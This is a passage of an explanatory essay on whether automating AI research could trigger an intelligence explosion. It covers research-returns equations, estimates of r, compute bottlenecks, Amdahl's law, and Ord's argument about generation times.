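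Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, so does the other. If one measure grows to infinity in finite time, any similar measure does too. Elo ratings and odds of winning are similar in this sense, but odds and the share of games won are not, since the share can't exceed 100%.

The time horizon is probably not similar to intelligence either, because it becomes infinite once a system stops failing, as does the number of tasks between mistakes. If a system has a fixed 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work, it completes half of all tasks that take 69 hours. If the chance is 0.1%, the horizon is 693 hours, and if it is zero, the horizon is infinite.

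Ord points out that METR's tasks have mostly been routine professional computer work. A system with an infinite horizon would do that work perfectly at any length, but it might still learn slowly from new examples, forget what it learned last week or have few original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less compute. Ord also notes that the horizon measures duration, not speed. A system that can work for a year without a mistake doesn't necessarily finish the next round of AI research any sooner.

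### Has AI progress sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested four measures for acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems for which a model has to write working code. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. To compare the curves' forecasts, they fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

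The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Overall, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and was two to three times as steep. The test used the logarithm of the time horizon, so each straight line for that metric represents exponential growth, with a faster exponential replacing a slower one.

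One would expect this kind of break if engineers had found one much better method, just as a single upgrade to the workshop's tool makes the line steeper but leaves it straight. The data don't rule out continuing acceleration, though. When each measure is considered separately, several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The test also can't isolate AI's own contribution to the research, which METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

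*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. AI companies could scale this up quickly because it started as a small share of their computing budgets. The post therefore predicted that the older pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had become a large share. The exponential trend continued in METR's November update, which is some evidence against an early slowdown, but the predicted slowdown could still come in 2027.

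WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that AI companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The data may also be too limited to show acceleration, since they cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

The measures that did speed up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. That makes it easy to reward a model for success thousands of times. It is much harder when nobody can quickly judge success. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work that month, and none of the models,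 including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of employees.

These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not that they are improving at it more slowly. Testing that requires measurements over time, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) collects a few from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Four months at one company is limited evidence. But an AI system would have to choose research directions well to take over the improvement of AI from people, and success at that is also slow to confirm.

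## Does each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

An improvement to AI software uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more research. But it also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so more research gets done. The growth exponent p depends on which effect is stronger, and most attempts to compare them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

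### Jones's research equation

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is again the capability level, here the efficiency of AI software. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, perhaps because several of them work on the same idea. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

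The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. Each time A doubles, a fixed team's percentage growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3.1, so each doubling of productivity cuts a fixed team's growth rate by 88%.

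If β is between 0 and 1, as for chips, a fixed team's yearly additions to A grow in absolute terms but shrink as a percentage of A. If β is above 1, they shrink by both measures. The growth exponent for a fixed team is 1 − β, which was 0.8 for chips and about −2 for the economy.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the compute that runs them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

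dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Progress is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β, and call r the returns to research.

The name makes sense because r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the simplest case, where λ is 1, adding up Jones's equation over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to all the research done so far. Doubling that total doubles A^β, so A itself doubles 1/β times. If β is 0.5, for example, twice the research gives four times the efficiency.

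*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the model, and one and a half times as many in the other.

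| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers, if they triple | Months | Papers, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. But the number of researchers doubles each time efficiency does, so progress slows only if the number of papers needed for the next doubling more than doubles. In the first version, r is about 0.63, and each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before. In the second, r is about 1.7, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

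Values of r are easy to misread because papers use the letter for different things. Some use it for the growth exponent, p, which is a different number. If λ is 1, an r of 3 gives a p of only 1.67, and p stays below 2 however large r gets, unless ideas stop getting harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses r for the baseline productivity of research, which is closer to δ. Raising that r speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies its own gains. Burtsev's threshold is a separate ratio that compares the gain returning through the loop with the rate at which research gets harder.

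Even an accurate value of r doesn't determine how fast progress accelerates. Since p − 1 equals λ − β, two fields with the same r can have quite different growth exponents. If r is 3 and there is no duplication (λ = 1), each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If r is still 3 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long.

The threshold also assumes that nobody adds chips. If r is 0.8 and the compute running AI researchers grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows exponentially, four times as fast as compute (the multiple is r/(1 − r)). With a human workforce growing at the same rate, efficiency would grow only 0.8 times as fast as the workforce. A loop just below the threshold would slow down on a fixed stock of chips, but ordinary growth in chips could still produce very rapid exponential growth in software efficiency.

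### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that diminishing returns undermine Good's conclusion. Good's machine may be better at research than its designers, but it also faces a harder problem, and so does each of its successors. As part of his evidence, Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law. He also points to fields where exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, although that contrast depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, as it does with Elo ratings.

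The objection shows that an explosion isn't certain, but it doesn't rule one out. Jones's equation already includes diminishing returns as β, and growth can still be faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. The chip industry is an awkward example for Thorstad. Its research effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, but density doubled more than 21 times, so r was about 5. If research labour had risen in proportion to density, it would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work, with p at about 1.8. The economy-wide figures suit his argument much better. With a β of 3.1, p would be about −1.1, so progress would slow down even if machines did all the research.

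So both sides can agree that ideas get harder to find and still disagree about whether an explosion follows, because they disagree about how large r is for AI software and how long it would stay that large. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do. They see no reason why this limit should be just above the level of the first systems that can do all AI research. By their estimate, the brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations on the way to adulthood, while the largest AI training runs of early 2025 already used nearly a hundred times as many. This suggests that training could become much more efficient, but it doesn't show how hard the improvements would be to find.

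### Estimates from chess and other software

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency, A, by the growth rate of research input, L. This works only when both are growing exponentially at steady rates. The growth rate of A, δL^λ/A^β, is then constant, so L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as L.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows how badly estimates of r can go wrong. Its best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho measured gains in efficiency by how much extra computing time would have raised Stockfish's Elo rating as much as its new versions did between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives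 an r of 2.4. When they fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83.

If 0.83 is right, a 23% yearly increase in tests could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish's progress should have been slowing. The estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1. The fit also has to account for a sharp improvement in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. And developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the number of tests would be partly a result of progress instead of its cause.

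Missing the threshold by this much would make little difference at first. With these exponents, p is about 0.92, so if chess programs did their own research on fixed hardware, each doubling of efficiency would take 6% longer than the last.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They combined this rate with a count of the authors publishing in each field and a very broad initial assumption about r, whose 90% range ran from 0.03 to 37.

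| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend well below it. The exception, SAT solvers, has some of the weakest data. Its two-year doubling time combines the usual figure for Moore's law with a remark in another paper that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the same work, gives more weight to chess because the data are much better.

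Counting authors is also a crude way to measure research. If newcomers to a booming field contribute less than its veterans did, true research input has grown more slowly than the author count, and r is higher than estimated. If researchers owed much of their progress to faster computers, r is lower than estimated, and scarce compute could slow the loop. Erdil and colleagues could not establish from Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide data that research input affects productivity. The two series rise together so closely that 66 years of data separate λ from β only about as well as three would. The estimate of r, roughly 0.25 to 0.3, is fairly stable if one assumes that research matters, but the data alone hardly support that assumption.

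### Estimates for AI

Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate of r, 1.4, and argue that r is probably higher for AI as a whole. The vision data cover only the efficiency of training. Developers also improve models after training, for example by giving them tools, and Anthropic once guessed informally that these gains were about as large as those from better training algorithms. Eth and Davidson think that including them could double r, and that counting new abilities as well as savings in compute could double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

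Eth and Davidson also compare algorithms in general with the number of people working on them. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. The same shortcut overstated r threefold for chess, and they themselves advise treating this result with especially great caution. The two doublings are judgements too, and without them the remaining evidence comes from a field whose range already included values below 1.

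These studies also don't measure the quantity the derivation needs. For L = CA, A has to be the efficiency of running AI researchers, but the vision data measure training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs. Eth and Davidson cite one reassuring comparison from OpenAI, in which the compute needed to run image recognition halved every 15 months and the compute needed to train it halved every 16.

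Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure running costs directly. His main source is the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Pooling this with three estimates from training implies that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so r is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Other published estimates of r for software have central values between about 0.8 and 4.

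Tadepalli adds a second condition, because adding copies of an AI system does little for research tasks it can't do. In his model, people do those tasks, and the ceiling on total research depends on the share of tasks that only people can do. Under his central assumption about how easily one kind of research work can replace another, halving that share raises the ceiling about sixfold. The loop accelerates only if this ceiling and the supply of AI labour both rise fast enough. Research reaches the ceiling if AI systems only become more efficient, and the same compute is just spread over more tasks if they only gain new abilities.

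To estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of 96 METR tasks. He finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in horizons to better software. From these figures, he estimates capability returns of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The weak point is the use of METR's tasks to represent AI research. If research has many more very long tasks than METR's collection, and other work can't substitute for them, the estimate falls to about 0.5.

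Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but he warns against reading this as a probability because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The simulations are more informative about efficiency, which is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of them. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and his plausible range for that rate runs from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Like the chess estimate, his divides one growth rate by another, so his r could be too high for the same reason.

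### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues describe AI research as a network in which each input affects others, rather than assuming that AI labour is compute multiplied by efficiency. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength, then add the strengths of separate loops. For example, if a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the loop has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

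Their basic model has two loops. In the first, existing software directly affects how easy further improvements are, and this loop has a strength of 1 − β in Jones's equation. In the second, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI does better research. Progress accelerates on its own if the two strengths add up to more than 1. When AI labour is compute times efficiency, the second loop has a strength of λ, so the sum is 1 + λ − β and the condition is again p > 1.

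To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product has to exceed 1:

- The first is the return to research. They assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, so this factor is 1.
- The second is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the factor they know least about.
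- The third is how strongly the index responds to efficiency. Across past models, doubling effective compute added about 4.5 points, which makes this factor about 6.5.

The second factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. This means that if doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, those 4.5 points must double research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

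The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift from AI in a survey published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have taken almost a twelvefold gain.

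Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. An uplift in people's own tasks also raises total research effort by less, because research needs more than labour. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the return has been rising, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first.

The 15% threshold is no more certain than the 9% figure. It rests on an efficiency estimate from 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements together. Using the newer estimate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would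 lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation can't rule out that the loop is already strong enough, and it is useful mainly for identifying what to measure.

Like the estimates of r, it also assumes that returns on human research apply to AI research. One METR experiment gives a reason to doubt this. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human returns declined much less.

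Elasticities can also change as AI improves, so the loop may accelerate for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total by 49.5%, and further progress on that step can never save more than half. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a growth spurt in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other economically useful work.

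### Linking software to chips and the economy

The discussion so far has treated compute as fixed or growing for outside reasons. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the feedback loop. Its model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in others more productive.

Two sectors can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8% and chip research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8% and software research by 0.3%. Each sector would be below the threshold by itself, but if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, and the pair accelerates. Burtsev finds the same effect among AI companies, which may jointly pass the threshold by learning from one another even if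 each would fall short alone.

Davidson and colleagues also add an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors is enough to produce a singularity, within six years on their assumptions. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated quickly enough.

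This considerably lowers the threshold for software. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop through AI research has a strength of about 0.6, because 9% is about 60% of the required 15%. Economic loops would have to supply only the other 0.4. Nobody has measured them well, and there is little sign of them in the wider economy yet. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An economic loop is easier to see within AI companies, where better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building the chips and the power stations to run them.

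## What limits the speed of the loop?

Even if each improvement makes the next one easier, a loop can go no faster than its slowest necessary step. As long as AI systems can do only some of the work of AI research, the slowest step may well be the work left to people.

### The work left to people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it ten times as fast as people can. Those 90 days shrink to 9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it can never go more than ten times as fast.

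Computer designers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when part of it is split across many processors. The law also applies to projects that use AI. If AI does a share s of the work x times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1/((1 − s) + s/x) times as fast.

| AI's share of the work | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI instant |
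|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of tasks, but a real lab can change the mix. If code costs almost nothing, a researcher can have five designs built and spend less time choosing between them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, a lab needs its inputs in fixed proportions. The higher the elasticity, the more easily it can make up for a shortage of one input with more of another.

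In Tadepalli's model of AI research, output depends heavily on the elasticity. If 10% of the tasks require people and AI labour for the rest is unlimited, research output rises tenfold with an elasticity of 0, as in Amdahl's law. It rises 100-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, about 370-fold with his central value of 0.61, and about 760,000-fold with 0.83, the top of his range. If AI labour is instead limited to the equivalent of 99 times the human staff, the central value gives a 68-fold rise.

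We can therefore infer little about how fast a lab could go from knowing that AI does 90% of its work. The central value comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, rather than from a measurement of research tasks.

### More researchers on the same chips

AI could do every research task and still be short of chips for experiments. Suppose that a lab multiplies its research labour by ten while its experimental compute stays fixed. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, a standard formula in economics,

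research effort = compute^γ × labour^(1−γ)

where γ is compute's share of research spending if the lab spends its money efficiently. With equal shares, γ is 0.5 and effort grows with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the progress. A million times the labour gives a thousand times the progress. Each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but there is no ceiling.

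The Cobb-Douglas rule has an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits how fast progress can get, however much labour is added. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. The table gives both inputs equal weight and shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute doesn't.

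| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI have used an elasticity of about 0.7, estimated from US manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that such estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply it by thousands. They also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their ability or speed. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every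 researcher at a lab were as good as its best one.

The implied ceilings also seem implausibly low to Forethought, because unlimited superintelligent labour could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise all the lab's software, which should yield at least a tenfold gain in total. This is a judgement, and a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and it expects differences within that range to matter little early in an explosion. By the time labour has grown a thousandfold, however, the results at the two ends of the range differ by a factor of three. Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new chips.

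### What the laboratories' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI labs instead of borrowing a figure from manufacturing. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the labs responded as compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and labs use 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

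Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models, so that a given amount of compute buys fewer experiments as those models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

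The same spending can support both conclusions. A hypothetical lab spends $100 million a year on staff and the same on compute. The price of compute then halves and the lab doubles its compute budget, so it buys four times as much. It seems to be replacing people with cheaper compute. But if its largest model now needs eight times as much compute, an experiment at that scale costs four times as much as before, and the lab can run only half as many. The lab then seems to be spending more on something that has become more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good substitute.

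Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | Any compute counts | Only large experiments count |
|---|---|---|
| All four labs | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That is true of the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column, calculating compute prices differently was enough to push the estimate below 1.

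The data on research compute are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu took a news report's estimate that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption holds the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive.

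In Whitfill and Wu's model, the threshold for faster-than-exponential growth stays at p = 1 if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, compute caps research effort, and growth can be faster than exponential only if ideas get easier to find by themselves. In that case, people could produce such growth without AI.

The Cobb-Douglas rule falls between these two cases, but it still makes the threshold much harder to reach. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at the leading labs. Labour accounts for the other third, so once compute stops growing, the effective returns to research, r, fall to a third of their previous value. The central estimates of r fall from about 1.3 to 0.4 for computer vision and from about 1.9 to 0.6 for language models.

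### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

All of these calculations hold the supply of experiments fixed while AI labour grows, and that may be a mistake. The forum post *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* objects that the substitution formula describes a single moment, whereas an explosion depends on how ideas accumulate. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles too, whatever the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill's threefold reduction then disappears, and the original threshold for r applies again.

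This works only if the experiments don't have to grow. Better software reduces the compute needed to train a lab's largest model and to run its experiments by the same factor. If the lab uses the saved compute to build a more capable flagship, and researchers need experiments nearly as large as that new model, they can run no more of them than before. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the debate comes down to whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

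Some improvements in algorithms seem to depend on having more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that save more compute as models get larger. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could have trouble finding such innovations, and would gain less from them. But Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. If they had expected no new chips, they might have looked for other methods.

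The past decade provides the best evidence against a hard ceiling. According to Forethought, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments the world could run at nearly that size fell considerably. If large experiments were strictly necessary, software progress should have slowed, but it doesn't seem to have. A softer constraint is still possible, since the number of researchers grew quickly over the same years and may have made up for the drop in large experiments.

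A lab could test directly how labour and compute limit its speed by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper, or just asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Friction, and whether automation can outrun it

Nathan Lambert expects the growing complexity of the work to limit the loop more than any single input does. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he accepts that AI models have become central to AI development but thinks friction will increase as labs use more of them. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence.

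Lambert's main example is that AI agents can do only narrow tasks alone. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. A commercial model has to do many things well at once, and he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in its later training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the gains mustn't damage other abilities. The best researchers are good at making many ideas work together, which is much harder to measure with a score.

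He also applies Amdahl's law to teams of agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI models to have the same problem when they direct other agents. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions, so the thousandth copy may add very little, which means a low λ in the research equation. Executives will also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips, even at a lab full of agents.

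Lambert concludes that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He doesn't say on what scale, and recent progress is already roughly linear on some scales and exponential on others. His claim that friction exists is more convincing than his prediction of linear progress. Friction would have to grow about as fast as AI's contribution to research to keep progress linear, and his examples show only that it exists.

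The main answer to such arguments is that the set of tasks AI can't do keeps shrinking. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues first ignore bottlenecks in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* by assuming that tasks combine by the Cobb-Douglas rule. Under that assumption, AI has to take over only 13% of the tasks in every sector of the economy to make growth explosive. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less than the last, and the acceleration fades unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

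Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much human work limits the loop's speed. If 10% of the work requires people, the loop can run at most ten times as fast as it did originally. If that share halves every year, the limit rises to 20, 40 and then 80 times the original speed, and passes 10,000 times after ten years. If the share stops falling at 1%, the limit stays at 100 times, however fast the AI becomes.

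Tadepalli's figures imply that the human share of METR's tasks has been halving about every 100 days. At that pace, people would have less than 1% of their original work left after two years. Since people at the leading labs still have plenty to do, real research probably contains many more long tasks than METR's collection. The tasks Lambert has in mind are also hard to check, which makes them hard to train for. The human share may therefore shrink more slowly near the end, when the last few per cent matter most.

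### The time a round takes

More labour, more chips and better substitution all increase what a round of improvement achieves, but each round still takes time because experiments have to finish and some discoveries can only follow others. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual research equation ignores this, and so implies that a lab with enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

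The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in 1985 in which the rounds get shorter. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and that they need two years to double the speed. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

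after which computing speed is infinite. This is the growth equation with p = 2.

The example becomes strange well before the end. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times as fast and the next doubling takes 17 hours. After twenty, the next one takes one minute. In that minute, the AI systems would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and move onto them.

Ord makes this the centre of his argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time that one full round of the loop takes, whatever the size of the gain, the generation time. The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no generation time, because it treats improvement as continuous. Ord instead lets capability rise in separate steps, and proves that it reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two conditions both hold:

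- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

The first condition is much harder to meet. If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and ten finite gains can't add up to infinity. Even if the rounds get shorter, they may not shorten fast enough. If the nth round takes 2/n years, the first hundred take about ten years and the first million about 29, and the total time grows without limit. If the nth takes 2/n² years, infinitely many rounds fit into 3.3 years. The same narrow line separates A log A from slightly faster formulas in the continuous case.

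The second condition is easy to meet. The gains can even shrink, as long as their sum grows without limit, as it does for gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other.

Ord compares two extreme systems to show this. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 8 and 2,048 in the first three rounds, and after the fourth, just over two years in, it has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In the second system, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly less, and adds only 1/n to A. A is only about 3 after four rounds, but it becomes infinite after roughly a century.

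The comparison also shows that the word "singularity" is a poor guide to danger or speed, since anyone living through the first two years would worry about the first system. The theorem does, however, change the expected shape of the curve. If each round of a loop adds A² to A, the continuous version of the equation, starting from A = 1 with time in years, reaches infinity after one year. With rounds that each last a year, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million, which is far faster than exponential but always finite. Ord considers this kind of growth the default once rounds take time, although it needed a carefully chosen formula in the continuous equation.

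Doubling times can be misleading here. In the last example, they shrink towards zero because each yearly round contains more and more doublings, but the generation time stays at one year. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading labs to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

### What a minimum round length does

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But further changes to the scaffold soon stop helping if the model stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

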